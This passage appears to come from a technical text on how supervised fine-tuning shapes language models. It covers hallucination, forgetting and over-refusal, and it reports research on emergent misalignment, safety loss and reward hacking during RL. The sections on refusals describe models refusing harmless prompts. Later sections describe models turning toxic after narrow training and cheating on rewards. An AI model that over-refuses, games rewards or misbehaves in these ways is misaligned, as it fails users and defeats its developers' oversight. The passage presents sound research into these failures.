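The token that ends a response is also a reference token, so SFT trains a model to stop where the references stop. Small changes in that token's probability can have large effects on response length. If a model stops after each sentence with a probability of 0.2, its responses average five sentences, compared with ten at a probability of 0.1.

Changes in length can also distort judgements of quality. Stiennon and colleagues found that, in their summarisation experiments with 6.7-billion-parameter models, differences in length explained about a third of the advantage of training with human feedback over supervised learning. A comparison of fine-tuned models that ignores length may therefore make one model's content seem better when its responses are only longer.

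Fine-tuned models also pick up the teacher's phrasing. In the imitation study, Gudibande and colleagues found that the models' style became more like ChatGPT's as the training data included more of its outputs. This fits Ren and Sutherland's evidence that training on one ChatGPT text makes others more likely. The loss rewards a model for using phrases about as often as they appear in the references, even when they add nothing to the answer.

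If 30 per cent of the reference responses express doubt and the model can't tell which prompts call for it, the model minimises its loss by expressing doubt with 30 per cent probability on every prompt. Its hedges would then carry no information about whether its answers are right.

### Why unknown facts can teach a model to guess

The writer of a reference response may include a fact that the model hasn't learned. Training on that response might teach the model the fact, but it might also teach the model to state an answer whether or not it has learned one. A model's plausible but false statements are usually called *hallucinations*. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) credits this conjecture about training to several earlier writers, including Leo Gao, John Schulman and Yoav Goldberg.

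The mathematics of the loss supports the second possibility. Suppose the references give people's birthdays, and the model has no information about these people. The average loss is lowest, at ln 365 or 5.90 nats, when the model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. If it moved half its probability to "I don't know", the loss would rise by 0.69 nats. The loss therefore favours guessing, even though a guess would be wrong 99.7 per cent of the time.

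Changing the references changes the result. As with hedging, a model gets the lowest loss by answering "I don't know" as often as that answer appears in the references for such questions, a rate the developers choose. The loss can't adjust this rate to how often the model could answer correctly.

### Testing known and unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues tested the conjecture on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They used short questions such as "Where is Paris located?", covering 12 kinds of fact. To find out which questions the model could already answer correctly, they prompted it with each one using ten different sets of worked examples. For each set they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, giving 170 answers per question. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, and 36 per cent of the dataset fell into this category.

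They then built training sets of equal size with different mixtures of facts. They stopped training either when accuracy on separate development questions peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs, or after 50 epochs, by which point the model had fitted every training example. The test questions concerned facts that weren't in the training set, so the model had to answer from its earlier knowledge. The table shows test accuracy, in per cent, after training on one class of fact at a time.

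| How the base model did on the training facts | All test facts, early stop | All test facts, 50 epochs | Best-known test facts, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer always right | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Most likely answer sometimes right | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Never right | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

The best-known test facts are those for which the base model's most likely answer was right with every set of worked examples. After 50 epochs of training on unknown facts, the model got nearly half of these best-known facts wrong. It also learned little, answering only 3.2 per cent of unknown test facts correctly.

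The damage came from fitting the unknown facts, which the model did much more slowly than it fitted known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues removed the unknown facts from mixed training sets, early-stopped models performed about the same as before, but models trained for 50 epochs did better. The researchers summarised the pattern with a formula:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

where $k$ is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has fitted, and $u$ is the share that consists of unknown facts it has fitted. In a set with equal numbers of each, fitting all the unknown facts would cost 4.15 percentage points. For the mixed set that they used in another test, accuracy fell by almost the same amount, from 43.0 per cent at the early stop to 38.8 per cent after 50 epochs. The effect also appeared on seven kinds of fact that were absent from training,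 though with smaller coefficients.

These results also count against a strict version of the superficial alignment hypothesis. Training on facts that the model only sometimes got right worked better than training on facts it always got right, raising accuracy on test facts that it only sometimes got right from 60.1 to 69.9 per cent. The format was the same in both cases, so the choice of facts affected how well the model used what it already knew.

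In another experiment, the researchers replaced the reference answers for unknown facts with "I don't know". The table shows the outcome per 100 test questions when half the facts in the training set were known and half were unknown, calculated from the accuracy and response rates they reported.

| References for unknown facts | Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | Early stop | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
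| True answers | 50 epochs | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Early stop | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| "I don't know" | 50 epochs | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

Training on the new references removed well over half of the wrong answers, but also some right ones. Accuracy on the questions the model did answer rose from about 43 per cent to 61.8 per cent. It would have stayed at about 43 per cent if the model had chosen at random when to say "I don't know", so the model had learned something about which questions it was likely to get wrong.

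All these experiments used the same loss, and the differences in accuracy came from the references and the length of training. This is strong evidence that the choice of references contributed to the errors. The loss may have contributed too, since Gekhman and colleagues didn't compare it with another one. They also tested only one model, on short answers, and used falling accuracy as a proxy for hallucination. The results may differ for long answers, in which a model can mix known and unknown facts.

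Gekhman and colleagues cite similar findings from a 2024 study by Kang and colleagues, in which models answered unfamiliar test questions much as the reference responses had answered unfamiliar training questions. They also report that the developers of Llama 3 applied the idea by keeping fine-tuning examples consistent with the model's existing knowledge. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) criticises most of the earlier experiments for mixing different types of knowledge in training, which makes it hard to tell how new facts of one type affect answers about another.

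### Answers that leak between prompts

Some false answers may come from the training set. References for other training prompts keep gaining probability during SFT. Ren and Sutherland suggest that a model may therefore use phrases or facts from one reference when it answers a different question.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* cites more direct evidence, a 2025 finding that after a model had learned new facts, the names that serve as answers became significantly more likely even in irrelevant contexts. However, a name can still be too rare to appear after a significant rise.

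Leakage might explain some of the errors that Gekhman and colleagues attribute to a learned habit of guessing. Checking whether the wrong answers repeat names from the training set would help to separate the two. The distinction matters because a habit of guessing depends on whether the references train the model to answer when it doesn't know, while leakage comes from shared parameters. Even references with familiar facts could therefore cause leakage, as could other losses that raise the same references' probability.

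### Why a calibrated model states falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala (2024) prove in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that even perfect training data can lead a model to state falsehoods. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts that a model can't work out from other facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. It applies to models that are *calibrated*, meaning roughly that statements the model generates with a given probability appear about that often, on average, in real text.

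A classic estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good implies that if half of the facts in a large sample appear exactly once, about half of the facts in the next document will be new. A calibrated model trained on that sample must therefore assign about half its probability to statements outside it. But the model can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

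With a probability of at least 99 per cent over the choice of training data, the theorem gives

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; m - c - 300\,\frac{F}{H} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $m$ is the share of the $n$ training documents whose fact appears only once, $c$ measures how miscalibrated the model is, $F$ is the number of true statements of this kind, and $H$ is the number of plausible false ones. For example, if half of 100,000 training documents contain a fact that appears only once, and there are a million plausible falsehoods for every truth, a perfectly calibrated model would state falsehoods at least 48 per cent of the time.

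The theorem rests on several simplifying assumptions:

- The training data contain no false statements, and each document contains at most one fact.
- Plausible falsehoods greatly outnumber truths.
- After training, all the unseen statements are equally likely to be true. (A weaker version of the theorem relaxes this.)
- The model generates text without a prompt.

Kalai and Vempala also show that the bound can't be much higher in general. They construct a calibrated model, useless for other purposes, whose hallucination rate is no more than $m$. The theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable. It gives no reason to expect errors about arithmetic, which follows rules, or about facts that appear many times, such as the titles of well-known books. A model can also avoid falsehoods by giving up calibration, for instance by always saying it doesn't know.

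*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) connects calibration to cross-entropy. One way to adjust a model is to multiply the probabilities of all responses it puts above some probability threshold by a common factor, then rescale all probabilities to sum to one. If the model gives those responses more or less total probability than the training data do, some factor will lower the loss. A model that can make this adjustment will therefore match the data's total at the minimum. This is a weaker form of calibration than in the earlier theorem, but it is enough for a similar bound. The result is also consistent with measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

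The 2025 paper extends the theorem to prompts and to training data that include "I don't know". Suppose a model trains on 100 million questions and answers about birthdays, and a fifth of them are about people who appear only once. If the model is calibrated in the weaker sense, it will give a false date at least 18 per cent of the time.

All of these proofs assume error-free data, so the falsehoods come from missing information combined with a loss that favours calibration. This explanation fits pretraining well, but SFT only in part. Almost every prompt in a fine-tuning set appears once, so a model trained only on that set would give mostly false answers to questions about arbitrary facts. A real model starts SFT with knowledge from pretraining, and its error rate depends on how well the references match that knowledge.

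### Why errors survive later training

Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that several methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, reduce hallucinations. They argue that the usual benchmarks hinder further progress because most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points more on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this grading.

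One proposal is to state a penalty for wrong answers in the test instructions. If a correct answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses nine and "I don't know" scores zero, then answering with confidence $p$ scores $p - 9(1-p)$ points on average, which is positive only when $p$ exceeds 0.9. A model optimised for such a test would do best to say "I don't know" when its confidence is below 0.9.

This explanation attributes hallucination more to how developers measure success than to the SFT loss. The incentive is real, but the paper's evidence is a mathematical argument and a survey of benchmarks. It includes no experiment comparing hallucination rates between otherwise identical models trained under the two scoring rules.

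All-or-nothing grading can also affect SFT, through rejection sampling. Suppose developers ask a model 10,000 questions that it can't reliably answer correctly. It answers "I don't know" to half and guesses on the rest, and 5 per cent of the guesses are right. If the developers keep only right answers as references, they keep 250 lucky guesses and discard all 5,000 "I don't know" responses. These references are all true, but they resemble the facts that PaLM 2-S got right only in random samples. Training PaLM 2-S on such facts for 50 epochs lowered its accuracy on the facts it had recalled most reliably to 73.5 per cent.

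## Effects on behaviour outside the training examples

The cross-entropy loss covers only prompts in the dataset. Fine-tuning can still change a model's behaviour on other prompts, because the model uses the same parameters for all its answers. A model fine-tuned on cooking questions could start giving advice on burglary without any change in its loss.

Fine-tuning can make a model lose old skills, refuse harmless requests, help with harmful ones, or misbehave on subjects unrelated to its training data. In each case, the cause could be the cross-entropy loss, the choice of reference responses, or something common to all fine-tuning, including RL. Experiments can separate these causes only by changing one and keeping the others fixed.

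### Forgetting under SFT and RL

*Catastrophic forgetting* is when a model gets worse at old tasks while learning a new one. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) measured it in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one task at a time: IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions; or Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They then tested it on the other two tasks, as well as on mathematics and two safety tests.

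For SFT, the researchers generated references with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and kept only the correct ones. For RL, they used GRPO, which scores each response against the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. The table gives the results for the two larger models in percentage points. A negative drop means the model improved on the other tasks.

| Model and training task | SFT: gain on the task | SFT: average drop elsewhere | RL: gain on the task | RL: average drop elsewhere |
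|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT on Countdown puzzles also made the Llama model worse at ordinary conversation. Before training, its answers on AlpacaEval beat GPT-4's 41.6 per cent of the time. After SFT they never did, while after RL on the same puzzles they won 42.0 per cent of the time.

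In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the best trade-offs that SFT and RL could reach between learning a new task and keeping earlier skills. Because a badly chosen learning rate could make either method look worse than it is, they trained dozens of models under different settings. The experiments trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. RL left earlier skills nearly unchanged as accuracy on the new task rose. Models trained with SFT reached similar accuracy only by losing some of those skills, and the loss was sharpest when the new task was mathematics.

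Chen and colleagues had removed the incorrect references, so reference errors can't explain the results in the table. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers another mechanism, worked out for a simplified model that outputs a single token. Even correct references have a particular style, and fitting that style can move the boundary between right and wrong answers on an earlier task.

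The amount of forgetting also depends on which model wrote the references. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), references from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base. The paper attributes this to the closer match between the two Qwen models. But the Gemma model had already been instruction-tuned and the Qwen model had not, so Gemma may have forgotten more because it started with more abilities that fine-tuning could weaken. The fine-tuned Qwen model did better than the RL-trained ones on GPQA-Diamond, a science test outside the training task.

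### Why a covering loss can forget

Cross-entropy fine-tuning minimises forward KL, which favours covering everything the source might write. RL with a penalty for moving away from the starting model corresponds to minimising reverse KL, which favours concentrating on part of the target. One would therefore expect fine-tuning to preserve old behaviour better than RL, so its forgetting looks odd.

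Chen and colleagues examined this puzzle with bell curves instead of language models. Their target had two humps, an old one with 75 per cent of the probability, representing the model's existing knowledge, and a new one with 25 per cent, representing the new task. They started with a one-hump model placed over the old hump and trained it until its overlap with the new hump had risen by 0.9 (an overlap of 1 means full coverage). Its overlap with the old hump fell by 0.64 with forward KL and, as expected, by more with reverse KL (0.70).

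Chen and colleagues then gave the model two humps, one roughly over the old target hump and the other away from the new one. Reverse KL moved the second hump into place and left the first largely alone. Forward KL stretched the second hump and took probability from the first, which covered the target faster but reduced the overlap with the old hump by 0.12. They argue that a language model, with its many kinds of behaviour, is more like this two-hump model. Forward KL didn't reach the new hump when the learning rate was smaller, and reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the new hump was farther away.

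The training data offers a simpler explanation for part of this. In the forward runs, all the samples came from the new hump, so a loss that rewards covering the training data did not reward keeping the old behaviour. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) points out that the model with the lowest forward KL keeps an old behaviour only as often as old samples appear in the training data, which is never if there are none.

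The same paper proves that reverse KL disturbs a well-separated old behaviour only slightly, but in that proof the target explicitly includes the old behaviour. The two methods therefore differ in their targets as well as in the direction of the divergence. The bell curves also leave out prompts. A real model can answer puzzles in one way and emails in another, so learning a new way to answer puzzles doesn't have to take probability from the way it answers emails. The simulation makes it plausible that RL could forget less, but experiments on language models are needed to explain why it does.

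### Sampling from the current model

Chen and colleagues removed the differences between GRPO and SFT one at a time. Without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, models trained with GRPO still forgot about as little as before, except for the Llama models trained on IFEval. They also tried REINFORCE, an older RL method that doesn't compare each response with the group average. Models trained with it learned less than those trained with GRPO on every task but usually forgot just as little.

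That left the source of the responses, which in RL is the current model. Chen and colleagues tested this by keeping supervised training and changing only where the references came from. At the start of each epoch, they had the current Qwen model write new responses, then fine-tuned it on them. This version matched or exceeded ordinary SFT on the training task, with little or no forgetting. SFT on responses saved from an RL run also caused only slightly more forgetting than RL did. Since these runs used the cross-entropy loss, that loss can't be enough by itself to cause severe forgetting.

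Shenfeld and colleagues separated the source of the responses from the use of bad examples. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on chemistry questions with four methods:

| | Only correct responses | Correct and incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| Responses from fixed outside sources | SFT | SimPO, which trains on pairs |
| Responses from the current model | REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0 | GRPO |

The two methods in the bottom row forgot less and behaved alike, while SimPO resembled SFT. REINFORCE with these rewards amounts to fine-tuning on the model's own correct samples, so it never directly lowers the probability of an incorrect response. SFT's lack of an explicit penalty therefore doesn't seem to cause its forgetting. Neither experiment supports the explanation in a 2025 paper by Lai and colleagues, which attributed RL's benefit to negative examples and to how RL computes advantages.

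A result from Chen and colleagues complicates this account. Fine-tuning models on their own correct responses, all generated before training began, caused much more forgetting than RL did. Yet Shenfeld and colleagues prove that sampling from a model and keeping only the correct responses gives the always-correct distribution closest to that model. Training on such responses should therefore cause about as little forgetting as training can.

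A likely reason is that the proof describes the whole distribution, whereas the dataset held at most five responses per prompt and the model saw them twice. As with a single reference per prompt, the loss rewards memorising those few responses, even though this makes equally good ones less likely. Writing new responses every epoch makes memorising harder because the target keeps changing. Neither paper tested this explanation, for example by increasing the number of responses per prompt.

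### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues claim that one quantity predicts forgetting for SFT and RL alike. It is the KL divergence from the starting model $\pi_0$ to the fine-tuned model $\pi$, averaged over prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

In the bleach question, two correct solutions are at different distances from the starting model. Before training, the model opened with "Don't" half the time, "No" a fifth of the time, "Yes" a fifth and "seven" a tenth. If a grader accepts any safe opening, the nearest correct solution keeps "Don't" and "No" in their old proportions, with probabilities of 0.71 and 0.29. Its divergence from the starting model is 0.36 nats, averaging over the new model's answers. A model that always opens with the reference, "No", is just as safe, but its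 divergence is 1.61 nats. RL can converge to the first solution, while SFT on this reference moves the model toward the second.

The researchers tested the claim on small networks that labelled handwritten digits. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd one, so there were many right ways to answer. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the networks had learned to classify earlier. The divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting across both methods, while the size of the weight changes explained only 34 to 58 per cent, depending on the measure.

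They also worked out which correct labels would change the network least, and trained on those with the ordinary supervised loss. This version of SFT caused less forgetting than RL. Since the SFT runs that forgot the most used the same loss, this is strong evidence that the choice of references matters, at least in a small network.

The link between divergence and forgetting is weaker in language models. Shenfeld and colleagues report that divergence explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting in their language models. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 across all their models, methods and tasks, which corresponds to about 27 per cent of the variation. RL had both a small divergence and little forgetting, but between the two kinds of SFT, a larger divergence did not always come with more forgetting. When Llama 1B was trained on MMLU, SFT on its own earlier responses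 produced a divergence of 39.3 and a drop of 34.6 points, while SFT on the larger model's responses produced a larger divergence of 48.4 but a smaller drop of 28.9 points.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though each figure came from only six training runs. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a reason the prediction might fail. It proves that a small divergence on the *old* task's prompts limits forgetting, and notes that a small divergence on the new task's prompts helps only if the two sets of prompts are similar enough.

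A rival explanation is that SFT changes the parameters more than RL does. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) found much larger changes from SFT than from RL in every layer, and suggested that this is why SFT after RL erases what the model learned from RL. The digit experiments count against parameter change as a general predictor, but they don't test SFT after RL. On present evidence, distance from the starting model distinguishes RL from SFT well but is a poor way to rank different SFT runs.

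### Refusals that spread to harmless prompts

Developers often use SFT to teach a model to refuse certain requests. If every prompt in the dataset is harmful and every reference is a refusal, a model that refuses everything has the same loss as one that refuses only what it should.

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, used cross-entropy fine-tuning on reference responses as a baseline for their own method. They fine-tuned six Llama and Gemma models separately on each of five categories: crime, hate speech, health advice, legal opinions and sexual content. Each training set contained about 700 prompts, each paired with a refusal. They tested each of the 30 resulting models on 500 new prompts from its category and 500 harmless ones.

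Before training, the models refused about 1 per cent of the harmless prompts. Afterwards they refused between 18.6 and 99.2 per cent of them, along with at least 93 per cent of the prompts they were meant to refuse. Two of the Llama models refused at least 92 per cent of harmless prompts whichever category they had trained on. These models would have scored very well on a test that contained only harmful prompts.

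Kasliwal and colleagues blame these effects on the lack of opposing examples. Their contrastive methods use cross-entropy to train one copy of the model to refuse harmful prompts and another to comply with the same prompts. They then subtract the complying copy's weights from the refusing copy's and add a multiple of the difference to the original model. The subtraction should remove any side effects that the two kinds of training share.

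The evidence for this explanation is mixed. For Gemma-3-4B, the researchers report results at several multiples, so the methods can be compared when both refuse nearly all the prompts in the category. The last two columns use the smallest multiple at which the contrastive method refused at least 98.5 per cent of these prompts. The version of the contrastive method shown could change every layer, as the baseline could. All figures are percentages.

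| Category | Refusals only: category | Refusals only: harmless | Contrastive: category | Contrastive: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 99.8 | 57.0 | 99.2 | 42.0 |
| Hate speech | 99.6 | 18.6 | 98.6 | 23.8 |
| Health advice | 99.4 | 83.4 | 99.0 | 89.2 |
| Legal opinions | 99.2 | 90.8 | 99.4 | 95.6 |
| Sexual content | 99.6 | 68.6 | 99.0 | 32.2 |

The contrastive method did better on crime and sexual content but slightly worse on the other three. Much of the baseline's poor performance may therefore come from how strongly it pushes the model towards refusal. The contrastive method's practical advantage is that developers can lower the multiple, while the baseline has only one setting. At a smaller multiple, the model refused 83.6 per cent of the crime prompts and only 2.2 per cent of the harmless ones. The original model's behaviour also matters. It already refused 64.6 per cent of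 the hate-speech prompts but only 1 per cent of those asking for legal opinions, so for legal opinions it had to learn a mostly new distinction from examples on only one side of it.

Adding ordinary prompts with ordinary answers is a more direct remedy. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* fine-tuned two Qwen models and one Llama model on 1,000 refusals and 20,000 ordinary examples. None of the models refused everything, but all three often refused harmless requests that sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process. On an ordinary prompt about how hurricanes form, the smallest model's probability of refusing reached about 10 per cent partway through training. That figure may be too high, because the researchers summed the probabilities of a list of openings that includes "No," and overlapping phrases such as "I'm not able" and "I'm not able to provide you with".

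The paper attributes the problem to an effect Ren and Sutherland described, in which training on one prompt changes a model's output on similar prompts. Harmful prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful were very similar from the start, and SFT hardly changed that. The researchers therefore tried two remedies. One added prompts of the harmless kind, with proper answers, to the fine-tuning data. The other kept the original data and loss but first trained the model to represent the two kinds of prompt differently. The table shows the percentage of harmless but harmful-sounding prompts that each model answered on the OR-Bench benchmark.

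| Model | Refusals and ordinary examples | Harmful-sounding prompts added | Representations separated first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72 | 69 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34 | 53 | 71 |
| Llama-3-8B | 59 | 59 | 85 |

The separated models stayed about as safe on harmful prompts, or became safer, though they lost some accuracy on knowledge tests. The fine-tuning data and the loss were the same in the first and last columns, so the difference must come from the state of the model when SFT began, which supports the explanation based on similarity. Neither study trained on the same prompts with RL, so the loss could also contribute. An RL run with a grader that penalised needless refusals would give the model information that a set of references lacks, and would show how much that information helps.

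### Weaker safety after harmless training

The reverse problem arises when developers fine-tune a safety-trained model on harmless tasks. Every reference answers its prompt, so the loss doesn't distinguish a model that still refuses dangerous requests from one that has stopped refusing. Qi and colleagues drew attention to the danger in 2023 in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* Researchers now consider the effect so common that Chen and colleagues chose safety tests as a good way to detect forgetting.

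*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) measured catastrophic forgetting across many training settings. The researchers fine-tuned models of different sizes on GSM8K, a set of harmless school mathematics problems, and scored their safety and helpfulness with separate reward models. Both scores fell as the models moved further from their starting points, though larger models lost less. The decline in both scores suggests general forgetting rather than a specific weakness in refusals.

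Chen and colleagues' results suggest the same thing, since their average drops include two safety tests and were far larger for SFT than for RL. But the average also includes mathematics and other skills, so the same average drop could occur whether a model lost most of its safety training or hardly any of it. Separate safety scores for their three training methods would come close to identifying the cause of any safety loss. If SFT on freshly written responses preserved refusals and SFT on another model's responses did not, the cause would be the reference responses. If RL on harmless puzzles also weakened refusals, the cause would be fine-tuning in general.

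Mixing a small share of refusals back into the data can fix this, but it brings back the first problem. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5 per cent of the examples and produced safe responses to about 95 per cent of harmful prompts. The paper's own runs used a similar share, and the resulting models refused harmless requests that only sounded dangerous.

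### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes experiments in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on programming requests answered with code that contained security flaws. The models went on to write insecure code, but they also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that harmful answers appeared about 20 per cent of the time in GPT-4o and about 50 per cent in GPT-4.1.

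In Betley and colleagues' controls, models fine-tuned on secure code didn't change in this way, so fine-tuning on code wasn't enough to cause the change. Neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. All three kinds of fine-tuning used the same loss function. The two insecure-code datasets differed in whether the user had asked for insecure code, which is a proper answer for someone teaching a class on security but a harmful one for someone who wants a working program.

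Later experiments showed the same pattern with other narrow datasets, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. They then extracted a vector representing honesty from the original model and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations. This cut the rate to between 20.8 and 24.2 per cent and made the model more honest than it had been before fine-tuning, which suggests that it had kept much of what the original model had learned about honesty.

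The loss doesn't explain why the effects of such training spread beyond the examples, since a model that gives bad advice only about money and one that gives bad advice about everything can fit the financial references equally well. The survey describes work by Soligo and colleagues, who found a single direction in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's activations that controls the effect. Adding it to the original model made up to 50 per cent of answers misaligned, and removing it from the fine-tuned model restored good behaviour. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which Soligo's group argues that training finds the broad solution more easily than the narrow one. On this view, the model already has a direction for bad behaviour in general from pretraining, and shifting along it is the quickest way to lower the loss.

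### False answers without harmful content

Developers rarely fine-tune on deliberately harmful advice, so Villegas-Suarez and colleagues asked whether merely false data have the same effect. They collected wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, had another model rate how wrong each was, and sorted them into five levels. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B separately on each level and, as a control, on correct answers.

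After training on the mildest errors in mathematics, the model gave misaligned answers to 4 per cent of unrelated questions. After training on the most absurd errors, the rate was more than 60 per cent, with little loss of general ability. Models trained on correct answers stayed at the original rate, which suggests that ordinary SFT on correct answers doesn't cause this kind of misbehaviour, though it may still affect refusals. The low rate for mild errors is reassuring for developers who don't check every reference, since accidental mistakes are probably closer to mild errors than to absurd ones.

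The researchers propose that the misalignment comes from training a model to state things it still represents as false. To test this, they invented false outcomes for 12 recent events. One dataset only asserted the false outcome, while another described a world in which it was true, with its consequences. Training on the second kind of dataset produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to score how strongly the model represents a statement as true. Among models trained on bare assertions, those for which the probe still favoured the true outcome more strongly after training were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another.

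This is good evidence that the model's earlier knowledge matters, but it comes from only 12 facts, and the two datasets differ in wording as well as in how convincing they are. Even at the same probe score, models trained on bare assertions tended to be more misaligned, so the score isn't the whole explanation. A cleaner test would be to fine-tune two copies of a model on identical false answers after teaching only one of them, from other documents, that the answers are true.

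Developers who screen references only for harmful content would let nearly all of the false answers through. Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful text, flagged at most 2.2 per cent of each false-fact dataset. Llama Guard and a GPT-4o judge each flagged 76 to 99 per cent of overtly harmful medical and financial datasets.

### RL and inoculation prompting

Emergent misalignment can also arise from RL, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite two studies in which it did. In a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, it arose from *reward hacking*, when a model learned to get high scores by cheating during RL on real production tasks. In a 2026 study by Jørgenvåg and colleagues, RL caused it with rewards that had no harmful content. Cross-entropy is therefore not necessary for the effect, and the controls with secure and educational code show that it isn't sufficient either. SFT and RL both make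 some behaviour more likely, and what that behaviour implies about the model's general character seems to matter more than which method was used to train it.

The methods may still differ in risk, because RL can only reinforce bad behaviour that the model already produces sometimes, while SFT can train it on harmful responses it would never have written. To measure how much the loss contributes, researchers would need to train copies of the same model with each method until both wrote insecure code equally often, and then compare their answers to unrelated questions. None of these studies reports such a comparison.

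The educational control suggests a way to limit the damage, called *inoculation prompting*. Developers request the bad behaviour in the training prompts, with an instruction such as "write code with a security flaw", and leave that instruction out when people use the model. Because the bad response follows the instruction, training on it does less to encourage bad behaviour when nobody asks for it.

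The size of the gradient is another reason this might work. Suppose a model gives the first flawed token a probability of 0.05 after an ordinary request and 0.8 after a request for flawed code. The upward push on that token's logit is one minus its probability, so it falls from 0.95 to 0.2. The remaining push applies to a prefix that contains the instruction, so its effect on ordinary prompts depends on how similarly the model represents the two.

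The protection appears incomplete. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues in which inoculated models behaved well on general test questions but still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the training data. Diluting the bad examples with good ones, or fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, had the same result. A model could therefore pass a standard safety evaluation and still misbehave when a user's request resembles its training data, so the evaluation needs to include questions that closely resemble the fine-tuning prompts.

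## Training with an added penalty for undesired responses

Developers who have preference pairs can add a training term that penalises rejected responses, which plain SFT doesn't do. Unlikelihood training, ORPO and direct preference optimisation are three well-known methods for this. Each can make a rejected response less likely, but the probability that response loses has to go to other responses, which aren't always good.

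### Penalising listed tokens

Welleck and colleagues introduced *unlikelihood training* in 2019 to make language models less repetitive. At each position, developers list a set $C$ of unwanted tokens, such as words that the text has just used, and add a penalty for each one:

$$L = -\log p_r - \alpha \sum_{c \in C} \log(1 - p_c)$$

Here $p_r$ is the probability of the reference token, $p_c$ that of an unwanted token, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. In each training step, the penalty pushes each unwanted token's logit down by an extra amount proportional to $\alpha p_c$. It pushes the other logits up by the same total amount, divided in proportion to their probabilities.

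In the four-token example about bleach, one cross-entropy step on "No" lowered the probability of the harmful opening "Yes" from 0.20 to 0.16. If we add an unlikelihood penalty on "Yes" with $\alpha = 1$, the probability of "Yes" falls to 0.13 instead, and the harmless "Don't" ends at 0.33 rather than 0.30. Among answers that don't start with "No", the share starting with "Yes" drops from 25 to 23 per cent with the penalty, whereas cross-entropy alone raised it to 29 per cent.

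The penalty therefore distinguishes bad alternatives from good ones only because someone chose which token to penalise. "Yes" isn't a very good choice, since a good response such as "Yes, that is dangerous" also starts with it.

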